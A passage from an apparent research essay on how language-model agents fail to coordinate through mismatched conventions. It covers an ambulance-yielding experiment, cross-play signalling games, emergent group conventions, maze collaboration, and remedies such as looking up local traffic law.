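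The last row assumes that each model has a 53 per cent chance of blocking the ambulance, for example by stopping in its path, whatever the other car does. The chance that neither model blocks it is 0.47², or 22.5 per cent. In this case the models would fail just as often if both had learned the American rules, so convention mismatch would explain none of the failures.

Hammond and colleagues report that the tuned models often conflicted over which side to yield to, which counts against this explanation. Mismatch probably caused many of the 31 failures, but they don't report how many involved one car going left and the other right.

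Researchers would need to test both same-rule pairs, two US-tuned models and two India-tuned models, because one rule may have been harder to teach than the other. GPT-3.5 may have been biased toward the right before fine-tuning, since so much English text about driving is American. Fine-tuning would then have had to overcome this bias in the India-tuned model but only strengthen it in the US-tuned one. Researchers who tested only US-tuned pairs might see almost no failures and miss a problem with the India-tuned model.

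Other research gives a reason to check each model's competence. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025) found that leading language models did well on basic traffic rules but had significant weaknesses in complex right-of-way situations. A model may correctly answer that drivers should pull left for an ambulance, yet choose the wrong action when told that its car is already in the left lane.

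The missing runs would take little work. Neither model received the other's move before choosing, so its choice couldn't depend on its partner's training. Researchers could collect each model's answer for each car in every scene, then pair the answers in any combination.

### Why the untuned copies did so well

The untuned copies failed in only 5 per cent of runs, but this may not mean that they were good at coordinating. They were the same model, read the same description and probably had the same tendencies, so they could make the same choice without reasoning about each other. That choice could also vary between scenes. If both moved to whichever lane looked emptier, they would go left in some scenes and right in others and still leave a lane free.

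Two untuned models from different companies would be a better comparison for cars built by separate manufacturers, and they might do worse because their defaults could differ. Even identical copies don't always have a shared default to rely on. Hayler and colleagues found that copies of several newer models failed to agree on a code in a signalling game.

The untuned copies may also have avoided failure without yielding. If two cars are in the same lane and both choose "maintain speed", the other lane stays open. A list of each model's actions would show whether the copies shared a convention for yielding or avoided failure without one.

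### No chance to communicate or adjust

Hammond and colleagues took the experiment's result as an example of how agents meeting for the first time can't always declare their convention. That is true of some encounters, but the experiment doesn't show how many, because it gave the models no way to tell each other what they planned to do. The researchers expect language models' ability to communicate to prevent many coordination failures, and see the remaining danger mainly in split-second decisions and cases where communication takes too many resources. Cars making way for an ambulance have a few seconds, which is too short for a discussion but long enough to exchange a message if they have radio links.

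The models also couldn't correct a mistake, whereas real drivers can see the car beside them start to move and change their minds. If both cars picked a side again at random after a clash, one extra attempt would cut the failure rate from 77.5 to about 39 per cent, and three would cut it to about 10. Clashes would still do harm by delaying the ambulance, but most would no longer leave the road blocked.

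### The models' age and attempts to repeat the result

Hammond and colleagues published the experiment in February 2025, but some of their case studies came from a 2023 hackathon, and the models date from that period. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was a reasonable choice then. When OpenAI announced the fine-tuning service in 2023, in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, it claimed that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could match or outperform the basic GPT-4 on some narrow tasks. Hammond and colleagues call the drivers "frontier models", but GPT-3.5 was already behind the model that wrote its training examples, and it is now several generations out of date.

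The researchers put all their code and materials in an online repository, but running the code again would not be enough to reproduce the result. *Has GPT-4 Vision Preview been replaced or removed?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports an error message saying that the preview version of GPT-4 Vision had been deprecated. Saved scene descriptions could be used in its place. The drivers are harder to replace because they are fine-tuned models, which OpenAI shuts down together with the models they are based on, according to its *Deprecations* page. A forum reply in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* quotes a notice that existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. A repeat of the experiment would stay reproducible for longer if it used models whose parameters anyone can download and keep.

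Nobody appears to have published a replication, with either the original models or newer ones. The closest later result comes from *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which took a driving policy trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested it on simulated Boston roads. In one example, a car drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. A second car also drifted left, and both ended up off the road.

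The Boston crash shows that a habit learned in one country can persist in another where it is dangerous. The cars in the example apparently all used the Singapore policy, so it doesn't show cars with different conventions meeting. The crash came from a mismatch between that policy and a road whose lanes, starting positions and goals suited traffic on the right. It is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem, so it can't provide a failure rate.

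### A better design

A stronger experiment would use training examples that differ only in which side drivers pull over to. GPT-4 wrote the American and Indian examples separately, so they may also have differed in length, clarity or advice about speed. Researchers could write one set for pulling right and create the other by swapping "left" and "right" throughout. They could also train a third model on the same number of driving questions that never mention a side, such as questions about stopping distances. If two copies of this control model failed more often than two untuned copies, fine-tuning itself would be causing some of the failures.

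Each model should then drive alone to show how often it obeys its rule and how often it makes a move that would block the ambulance even with no other car present. Researchers could use these results to predict how often each pair will clash, then compare the prediction with the actual rate when the models drive together.

The main test would pair every model with every other model and with its own copy. With the values of *q* and *s* from the simple calculation, and if the untuned model usually goes right, the failure rates should be roughly as follows:

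| | US-tuned | India-tuned | Untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US-tuned** | 22.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| **India-tuned** | 77.5% | 22.5% | 85% |
| **Untuned** | 15% | 85% | 5% |

If the untuned model usually goes left instead, the 15 and 85 per cent figures swap. Damage from fine-tuning, by contrast, would raise the failure rate for every pair that included a damaged model, whichever rule its partner followed. Researchers should also train each model more than once, because two models trained separately on the same rule may agree less often than two exact copies.

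Every pair should face the same scenes, so that none looks worse because it got harder ones, and the models should take turns in each car's position. Vinitsky and colleagues did much the same in their driving simulator, where they took half the cars from one training run and half from another and tested each pair of runs on the same 100 scenes. Hayler and colleagues ran ten rounds for each pairing of language models, which is enough to reveal large differences, but smaller ones require more. For a failure rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 15 points either way with 40 independent runs and about 7 with 200.

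Newer simulators could supply more varied scenes. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) generates encounters with emergency vehicles from seven adjustable templates. Other drivers respond to the emergency vehicle instead of following a script. The first version uses only one map and one level of emergency per template, so researchers would need to add more maps, including mirror images of the same road, to make sure the layout didn't favor one rule. *VehicleArena* (2026) already has current language models drive in a simulated city, with 80 basic tasks and 32 involving several agents. It could provide a setting where cars move continuously and have time to react.

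A simulator would also allow better measures than whether the cars blocked the road, such as how long the ambulance took, whether the cars collided and which way each one moved. A single measure can be misleading, as in *VehicleArena*, where two models drove at similar average speeds but one reached many more of its destinations in the multi-agent tasks.

To test whether communication helps, researchers should run the same pairs with and without messages and change nothing else. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used this approach in other tasks. It repeated each condition several times and varied factors such as who could communicate with whom, while keeping the agents' roles, prompts and goals fixed.

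Messages may not help much unless the models are trained to use them. In *LANTERN* (2026), hazard warnings raised the driving score from 34.6 to 75.5 for a model fine-tuned to respond to them, but only from 32.2 to 43.1 for the original model. These warnings described hazards the driver couldn't yet see, whereas two cars making way for an ambulance need to agree on what to do.

Agents can also communicate badly. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of coding agents one software feature each to build and let them exchange messages. Their success rate was on average 30 per cent lower than when one agent built both features, partly because the messages were vague, inaccurate or badly timed. Timing could also cause trouble on the road, because if both cars announce their plans at once and each switches to the other's side, they clash again. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same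 goal can avoid this if one announces its move and the rest follow. An experiment could therefore compare cars that send messages simultaneously with cars that take turns, with the first sender chosen at random.

Finally, researchers could vary what the models are told about their location, withholding it in some runs and stating in others that the road is in the United States or India, with traffic on the appropriate side. If the India-tuned model yields right when told it is in California, it has learned a rule that it applies only to India. If it still yields left, fine-tuning has made it do so regardless of location. Telling the models about each other's training would be less useful than giving them a shared location, because both might switch sides to match the other. A real car could almost always identify the country it was in, so the runs that state the location would best indicate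 how often such models would block an ambulance on a real road.

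## Experiments with general-purpose language models

In the ambulance experiment, researchers trained each model to pull over to a particular side. General-purpose language models usually have no special training for situations in which they meet other models, so they must work out from a description of the task what a partner is likely to do. Hayler and colleagues tested how well they do this, using tasks small enough to show where each failure came from.

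### Text agents, code agents and their pairings

The study used language models as text agents and as code agents. At every turn, a text agent reads the rules of the game, its own role and what it has seen so far, then chooses one move. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a short Python program for each role, and the programs then play without the model. A code agent therefore produces a complete joint policy, much as a training run does in reinforcement learning, whereas a text agent's policy can be observed only through its moves.

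Hayler and colleagues compared three kinds of pairing:

1. In self-play, a text agent plays with a copy of itself, or the two programs that a code agent wrote together play each other.
2. In same-model cross-play, a program plays with one that the same model wrote on a separate occasion. This is like changing only the random seed, and applies only to code agents.
3. In different-model cross-play, the partners come from different models, usually from different companies.

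The instructions explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high cross-play score. Code agents also read that policies often fail together because they adopt incompatible conventions or break symmetry arbitrarily.

### The Cat and Dog game

The most detailed results come from the cat-and-dog game that Hu and colleagues used to test off-belief learning. In this game, the sender can use a light to signal which animal it is. A right guess gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Removing the wall between the players loses 5 points but lets the guesser see the animal, so the pair ends with 5 points whatever either player thinks the light means. The sender can also quit for 1 point, and the guesser can quit for 0.5.

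If the guesser always guesses, signalling is better than removing the wall only if the sender is more than 75 per cent sure that the guesser uses the same code, since (5 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 0.75. A stranger uses the same code only half the time. A cautious guesser doesn't make signalling more attractive, because he should quit unless he is more than 52.5 per cent sure of the code, and quitting gives the pair 0.5 instead of the 5 they would get from the safe fallback of removing the wall.

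Most text agents signalled anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the code "light on means cat". In one game, it wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. It then matched the "action" of turning on the light with "Option A", the cat. Its partner, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, called "light on = dog" the natural convention because a light is an active warning. It guessed dog and did not consider quitting.

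Gemini's code worked with another copy of Gemini, but some models had no code at all. When Hayler and colleagues asked each model for its move 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal they saw. A light that is always on carries no information, so even a guesser who knew the sender's rule would be right only half the time. Two copies of Grok averaged −0.75 points and lost 53 per cent of their games, about what they would get by chance. Convention mismatch doesn't explain these losses, because the rule fails even when both players follow it. The models may assign "on" to the animal they see without working out what they would have done with the other.

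Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played as the theory recommends. When playing the sender, they removed the wall, and when playing the guesser, they quit if they saw only a light.

In a later round of tests, four models played every combination of roles, with five games for each. The table gives the average scores.

| Sender | Grok 4.5 guesses | Gemini 3.1 Pro guesses | DeepSeek V3.2 guesses | GPT-5.2 guesses |
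|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

Pairs of different models averaged 2.9 points, against 4.5 for pairs of copies. Five games per pairing are too few to rank the models, but the scores and their standard errors are enough to reconstruct what happened. In the 60 games between different models, the sender took the cautious option of removing the wall 45 times. In the other 15, the guesser relied on the light and was right 5 times and wrong 10 times. As a result, the pairs scored about two fifths less than they could have guaranteed by always removing the wall.

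Code agents gave a much clearer picture of mismatch. Each of five models wrote six pairs of programs for the game.

| Model | Own partner | Same model, separate program | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

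Nearly every program played almost perfectly with the partner written alongside it. With programs from other models, the average score fell to −0.51 and the pairs lost 51 per cent of games, as would happen if each program used one of two equally likely codes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were consistent from one program to the next, so a developer who tested only one of these models, even with many separate programs, would have found no problem. The middle column averages only three pairings per model. Grok's 3.33, for instance, is the average of two matches and one clash.

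### The other eight tasks

Two of the other tasks repeat the signalling game for ten rounds, with a blue and a red lever in place of the animals. In one, the sender presses buttons without knowing which signal each button shows. In Tiny Hanabi, the first player's move can reveal which of two cards he holds. The original game has one best code, and a "fixed" version has two. Narrow Tunnel and Brittle Bridge require one player to go first. In the Matrix Game, one player picks a row and the other a column, and several cells give the full reward. In Permuted Levers, the players have ten rounds to pull the same lever out of five, but each player sees the levers numbered in a different order.

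The table shows how often pairs failed badly, using a threshold that Hayler and colleagues set for each task. Text agents played only with copies of themselves here, because of the cost. The figures for code agents are averages over the five models.

| Task | Text: Grok 4.1 Fast | Text: GPT-5.2 | Code: own partner | Code: other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 9% | 0% | 51% |
| Ten-round signalling | 4% | 16% | 0% | 39% |
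| Same, with hidden buttons | 8% | 14% | 9% | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 10% | 1% | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi, fixed | 21% | 20% | 0% | 3% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 10% | 24% | 18% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| Matrix Game | 34% | 22% | 0% | 7% |
| Permuted Levers | 2% | 2% | 38% | 12% |

Hayler and colleagues conclude that the text agents had high failure rates on seven of the nine tasks, all except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. They set a strict standard because they expected tasks this simple to produce almost no failures. The exact count depends on what failure rate counts as high. Grok's 4 per cent in ten-round signalling is two failures in 50 games, only one more than it had in Permuted Levers. Some tasks also define failure more strictly than others. A game of Permuted Levers counts as a failure only if the players never match in ten rounds, and on average Grok pairs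 matched six times per game and GPT-5.2 pairs seven.

Comparing the last two columns helps separate mismatch from incompetence. In Cat and Dog, ten-round signalling and Tiny Hanabi, programs almost never failed with their own partners but often failed with strangers. In Brittle Bridge they often failed with both. The five-tile bridge collapses, with a 1,000-point penalty, if both players are on it for more than one turn in a row. A game also counts as a failure if the players take too long to cross. Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 failed about 60 per cent of the time with their own partners, so their failures with strangers are weak evidence of mismatched conventions.

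Permuted Levers reversed the usual pattern. Claude's programs matched in 2.3 of ten rounds with their own partners and in 9.2 with programs that Claude had written separately. The two players have to do different things after a miss. If both switch to the lever the other just pulled, they swap levers and miss again, but if one switches and the other keeps its lever, they match. Identical rules can therefore be a handicap, as when two driverless cars each wait for the other to enter a narrow street.

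### How wording creates and destroys focal points

Unlike reinforcement-learning agents, which usually receive their options as numbers or anonymous symbols, language models read the options' names, and a name can make an option stand out. The code agents relied heavily on alphabetical order, which looks like a good focal point because either player can work it out without having met the other.

In Cat and Dog it failed because the agents ordered the light's two states differently. Many programs put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. A strict alphabetical sort would also have made "off" mean cat, since "off" comes before "on".

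The models clashed similarly in a ten-round signalling game. The game's description listed the levers as blue and red and the signals as square and circle. Grok matched them in the order listed, so a square meant blue. Gemini sorted both lists alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek used a third code, in which a square meant that the correct lever was the same as in the previous round. In their reasoning, Grok described its rule as one other models would probably infer, and Gemini described alphabetical order as the most robust choice.

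Alphabetical order also depends on the language. Cat comes before dog in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two agents that keep the same order for the light but sort the animals in different languages will use opposite codes. This could happen if, for example, two agents visit the same website in different languages.

Text agents behaved differently when Hayler and colleagues changed the wording of the game but not the payoffs. When the light was red or blue instead of on or off, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo, which had played well before, removed it less often. Qwen3-14B quit more often instead, and even more so when the game was in German. Red and blue are no better or worse than on and off as signals, so an agent that had understood the game would have played all three versions the same way.

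The wording of a game sometimes led agents to the same convention. In the fixed version of Tiny Hanabi, the first player can use moves A and C to show whether he holds card 1 or card 2. Either assignment earns 10 points if both players use it, while a safe plan earns 8. The code agents converged on "A for 1, C for 2" and averaged 9.53 points when paired with other models. Methods that ignore names, such as other-play, would have used the safe plan and earned 8.

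The same habit of following alphabetical order lowered the models' scores in the original Tiny Hanabi. The payoffs there make "A for 2, C for 1" the only code worth 10 points in every case, but alphabetical order suggests a different one. Some programs used the code favored by the payoffs and others followed the alphabet, so the average score with other models was 6.48, below the 8 points available from playing safe.

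The lever game used to test other-play has one lever that stands out. Hayler and colleagues built a game with two, to study how players choose between them. One lever pays slightly more than the rest, at 1.01, and the other carries a big red arrow. Either lever works if both players choose it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the higher reward in this game and a related one.

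Language models did best in a game that resembles ordinary conversation. In Hint-Guess, each player holds cards marked with a number and a letter, and one player shows one of their own cards to indicate which of their partner's cards is the target. Text agents showed an exact match if they had one, and otherwise showed a similar card or reasoned by elimination, as people do. They played 48 games with each of four types of hand, winning every game with three types and 92 per cent with the hardest. The failures came from overcomplicating the hints. In one, a model showed 1B because the target was 1B, but its partner had devised an efficient code in which 1B stood for a different card, and guessed 1A.

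Models can also learn conventions from people and wrongly assume that their partner will follow them. Experienced Hanabi players tend to assume that a partner hints only at cards worth playing. In a small version of the game with a single life, Gemini 3 Pro pointed out all the 1s in GPT-5.2's hand to draw attention to a new red card. The hint also covered an older card, a useless duplicate of one already on the table. GPT-5.2 treated both cards as playable and played the older one, ending the game with a score of zero.

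### Playing with an identical copy

Because so many models called their own code natural, Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner in Cat and Dog was an identical instance of the same model. If a model has a consistent idea of which code is natural, this information should help, because two copies would use the same code and earn 10 points instead of 5.

The models took more risks, but most had no consistent code, and scores fell sharply. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When paired with a supposed copy of itself, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned on the light for either animal. Qwen3-14B and OLMo had removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time, and this fell to around 50 per cent when the animal was a dog. They also guessed more often when playing the guesser.

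The untuned copies in the ambulance experiment blocked the road in only 5 per cent of runs. Their task was easier in one respect, because two cars that make the same choice usually leave a lane free. In Cat and Dog, a copy has to pick a different signal for each animal, and do so consistently enough that another copy in the other role can infer the animal from the signal. Using identical copies helps only if the model's choice is stable when its role and the details of the situation change.

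### Capability and reasoning effort

Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems grow more capable. Hayler and colleagues' results only partly support this view.

Developers can set how much reasoning a model writes out before answering, and more reasoning generally improves results in mathematics and logic. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort, but the standard errors were about 1 point, so these differences could be due to chance. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, the small models were more likely to invent a convention and assume that their partner had thought of it too.

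More capable models responded differently. The table shows how often three of them, as sender, removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

If a sender signals whenever it doesn't remove the wall, and a stranger guesses right half the time, the sender's average score is 5 points multiplied by the share in the table. At high effort, that would be 3.7 for Claude Opus 5, about 2.5 for Grok 4.5 and 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra reasoning helped Claude a lot but made little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

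Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, did worse than Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion. But Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 5 points in each of its 20 games as sender, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had taken the risk of using its own code. Hayler and colleagues cite tests of full Hanabi by Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of different models scored higher when the models were stronger. The best pairs averaged about 15 points, with help from programs that worked out what each player could deduce.

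Hammond and colleagues' expectation rested partly on agents being able to communicate, which Cat and Dog does not allow. The game therefore tests whether a model notices that it lacks a shared convention, which seems to be a separate skill from those developers usually measure. A model may need to be quite capable to invent a persuasive argument for "light on means dog", and even more careful to realise that the argument for "light on means cat" is equally persuasive.

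### Groups that form their own conventions

Language models that start without a convention can develop one through repeated interaction. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created groups of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two random members each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was shown its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a group.

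Every group settled on a single name. Three of the four models tested did so within 15 rounds, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Larger groups of up to 200 agreed about as quickly. The agents reached agreement by keeping a name that had just worked and switching after a failure. In a version with two names, Q and M, one model did this after 99.4 per cent of successes and 97.3 per cent of failures. Two agents that met only each other could have kept switching at the same time and failing to match, but changing partners broke the cycle.

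When the list of names contained the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which individual agents strongly preferred from the start. Two such groups would have coordinated easily if they had met. When the list had only ten letters and didn't include A, different groups settled on different names, though some names won more often than others and the favorites varied between models.

Groups could also develop a preference that their members didn't have. Agents running on Llama 3.1 at first chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, no different from chance, but by their third encounter they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the model responded to its history. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, the agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.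 Testing single agents on their first move would not have revealed this uneven treatment, which is the kind that other-play removes.

Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent, for Llama 3 groups giving up a weak name, to 67 per cent, for Llama 2 groups giving up a strong one. Earlier experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25 per cent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name even when no such agents were added.

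Ashery and colleagues ran all the members of a group on the same model and did not pair agents from different groups. Their experiments show how a population can come to share a convention, and that separate populations may choose different ones, but they don't measure what happens when agents from those populations interact.

### Models that can talk to each other

Communication should prevent a mismatch if the agents notice the ambiguity. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on a task that requires conversation. Two agents each receive a copy of the same six-by-six maze, with a different half of the squares hidden in each copy. They can talk freely for up to 50 turns and must agree on each move before making it.

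The score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance remaining from the last valid position. A pair that gets six steps along an eight-step route scores 0.75. Each model first attempted mazes alone, with either the full map or both half-maps, and then with a copy of itself. Nearly all scored significantly lower in pairs, even though most could solve at least part of a maze alone. Davidson and colleagues call this difference the collaboration gap.

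The gap covers many kinds of failure, such as misreading the map or deferring to a partner who is wrong. In one clear case of convention mismatch, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and its partner, another copy of Grok 3, read them as column and row. As in Cat and Dog, the agents were identical but had no shared code, and neither stated its system. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same under both systems, so the opening messages gave no hint of a problem, but the agents disagreed about which squares (1,2) and (2,1) were.

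When a strong model worked with a weaker one, it mattered which went first. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 (±0.04) together when o3 went first and 0.62 (±0.06) when GPT-4.1 mini did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When o3 opened, it defined a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained the symbols on the map but not how it would refer to positions. The second model tended to imitate the style of the first, so a vague opening made even o3 less careful. Weaker pairs scored substantially higher when o3 wrote just the opening message and a weaker model then took its place.

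Some evidence also suggests that mixing models makes coordination harder. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. In a larger sample of conversations, the odds of a disagreement were 40 per cent lower for copies than for mixed pairs. But disagreements can be useful, since an agent that objects may be correcting an error. And when Claude Sonnet 4 was paired with models from two other companies, each mixed pair scored at least as well as two copies of either model.

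These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may explain their coordinates more carefully. A later maze experiment, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), gives both agents the same four letters for the moves. This removes one source of confusion, but the agents still need a common way to refer to squares when they describe their maps to each other.

### From small tasks to traffic

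Hayler and colleagues argue that success on their tasks is necessary but not sufficient for coordination in the real world. For traffic, it is too strong to call success at Cat and Dog necessary. A driver rarely has to invent a code on the spot, because the law defines what most lights and signs mean, and a model that gambles in Cat and Dog might still stop at a red light. The failure rates also don't carry over to roads, because the researchers deliberately removed from their tasks the laws and precedents that drivers mostly rely on.

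Narrow Tunnel resembles a one-lane bridge. Two players start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and need to change places. They can share any tile except the middle one. Each turn subtracts a point, and a quick crossing scores about −5. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs in which the player heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote programs in which that player goes first. If Claude's program is heading right and GPT-5.2's is heading left, both wait. If they swap ends, both try to enter the middle tile, and the game blocks both moves.

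Claude's programs were not even compatible with one another. Three pairings of programs it had written separately averaged −68.3, which matches the average of one quick crossing (−5) and two standstills (−100 each). With their own partners, the same programs always crossed quickly. A manufacturer that tested each version of its software only against itself would miss this fault, and could cause it by updating half its fleet.

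Text agents rarely got stuck in the tunnel. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −5.6 and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged −8.9, so even when they hesitated, they settled who should go first within a few turns. They chose each move after seeing the last one, as drivers do. But a language model may be too slow to consult at every moment on the road, and a program it wrote in advance would need the same ability to recover. Hayler and colleagues did not pair text agents from different models in the tunnel.

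The tests made coordination easier in one way than it would be between manufacturers. Both players normally read an identical description of the game, so a rule such as "the first option listed" or "the player heading right" meant the same thing to each. Two companies would write their own descriptions of a junction. If one car's software listed vehicles from nearest to farthest and another's listed them from left to right, both cars could give way to "the first vehicle listed" and still choose different vehicles.

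## Trials of remedies

Two agents can't clash over a convention if both follow the same written rule and the rule leaves them nothing to choose. Researchers have tried giving agents such a rule, letting them learn the local convention from behavior, letting them agree on a convention by message, and having them avoid arbitrary choices altogether. Of the trials described here, only those in which agents avoided arbitrary choices paired language models from different developers.

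### Looking up the local law

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, built LLaDA, an assistant that adapts a driving plan to local traffic law. It runs on GPT-4 and needs no further training. The driver or another program supplies four texts: the plan, the local driver's handbook, a description of the scene and a description of anything unexpected. LLaDA then works in three steps:

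1. GPT-4 reads the plan and the situation and suggests one or two keywords.
2. A program finds the paragraphs of the handbook that contain those keywords.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the plan to comply with those paragraphs.

For example, a driver from San Francisco who plans to turn right on red in New York City is told to do so only where a sign permits it.

In one test, 24 people each judged LLaDA's advice in eight cases, with the relevant law in front of them. They judged that the advice strictly followed the law in about 70 per cent of their answers, and rated it very or extremely helpful in 83 per cent. In another test, Li and colleagues found no dangerous advice in 50 examples of each of four situations, such as a red light or a pedestrian in the road. By the Wilson formula, the true rate of dangerous advice in each situation could still be as high as 7 per cent. The right answer in these four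 situations is also much the same everywhere, so the test provides little evidence of how well LLaDA adapts to local law.

A third test came closer to convention mismatch. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Driver, a language model that plans a car's path, on recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It then planned three seconds of driving in recorded scenes from Boston. With LLaDA's advice, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.58 to 0.56 per cent. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, and changes this small could be due to chance.

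LLaDA may have had little to correct. Without its advice, the planned position after three seconds was on average about a metre from the human driver's, so the planner must usually have been on the correct side of the road already. A harder test would use a policy like the one in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, which steered into oncoming traffic when transferred from Singapore to simulated Boston roads.

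In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an emergency vehicle approaches a driver from California from behind on a German highway. LLaDA advises the driver to move right and let it pass, which Li and colleagues connect with Germany's rescue corridor. But drivers in the leftmost lane form that corridor by moving left, so a driver in that lane who followed LLaDA's advice would steer into the gap that everyone else was opening.

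The description given to LLaDA omitted the driver's lane and the speed of the traffic. Moving right might be sensible on a free-flowing motorway, where drivers don't yet need to form a corridor. Even then, a Californian would have moved right without any advice, so the example doesn't show that LLaDA adapted the plan to German law. A newer model might retrieve the correct paragraph of the law, but it would still need to know the lane and the speed to apply it.

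Looking up the law also fails when the law leaves drivers a choice. India's statute doesn't specify a side, so two cars could both retrieve it correctly and still steer into each other. LLaDA also needs an accurate description of the scene, and a human driver has to notice something unusual before asking for help. Li and colleagues acknowledge that running a language model for each decision is too slow for a moving car.

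### Learning the local convention from behavior

Where the law is silent, or drivers ignore it, an agent can learn from what they do. Plain imitation needs many examples, because an agent that has seen only a few won't know what to do in other situations. Self-play gives an agent unlimited practice, but it may settle on the wrong convention. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich combined the two in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2019). Their agents trained with one another but also earned credit for matching a small sample of behavior from the group they were going to join. In simplified form, training maximises

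*J*(π, π) + λ × (average of log π(observed action))

where *J*(π, π) is the self-play return, π(observed action) is the probability that the agent would have done what the group member did, and λ sets the weight of the sample.

In the driving game, suppose one agent keeps right 99 per cent of the time and another keeps left 99 per cent of the time. Each passes its own copy safely in 98 per cent of meetings, so both score 0.98 in self-play. Suppose also that the sample contains drivers who keep right and λ is 0.1. The first agent's total is then 0.98 + 0.1 × log 0.99, or about 0.98, and the second's is 0.98 + 0.1 × log 0.01, or about 0.52. The sample breaks the tie, as a small fine for keeping left would.

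Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method on a simulated traffic task, a communication task and a team coordination task. In all three, a small amount of imitation made training much more likely to find the existing group's convention. However, the sample of behavior has to include situations where the convention applies. For example, few recordings of traffic show how drivers make way for an ambulance, although every recording shows which side of the road they use.

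Some conventions are harder to infer from recordings because they depend on moment-to-moment speed and position. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied how a pedestrian and a driver decide who goes first. Their 96 participants played a simple computer game in pairs, one controlling a pedestrian and the other a car whose path crossed the pedestrian's. Players could change speed but not direction, and each round lasted about six seconds.

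Each player started with 50 points and lost some for time spent changing speed. The first to get across gained 50. If they collided, both lost all their points, and then the driver lost another 100 and the pedestrian another 150. A pair could therefore earn almost 150 points in total if either player yielded promptly, but ended with −250 if they collided.

Yang and colleagues then had five language models take over from one player at 6,924 moments in the recorded games. All five were small, fast versions: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model chose a speed every half-second for two seconds, while the other player's recorded movements continued unchanged. A neural network trained on the human games then estimated the probability of a collision and the probability that the model's side would cross first.

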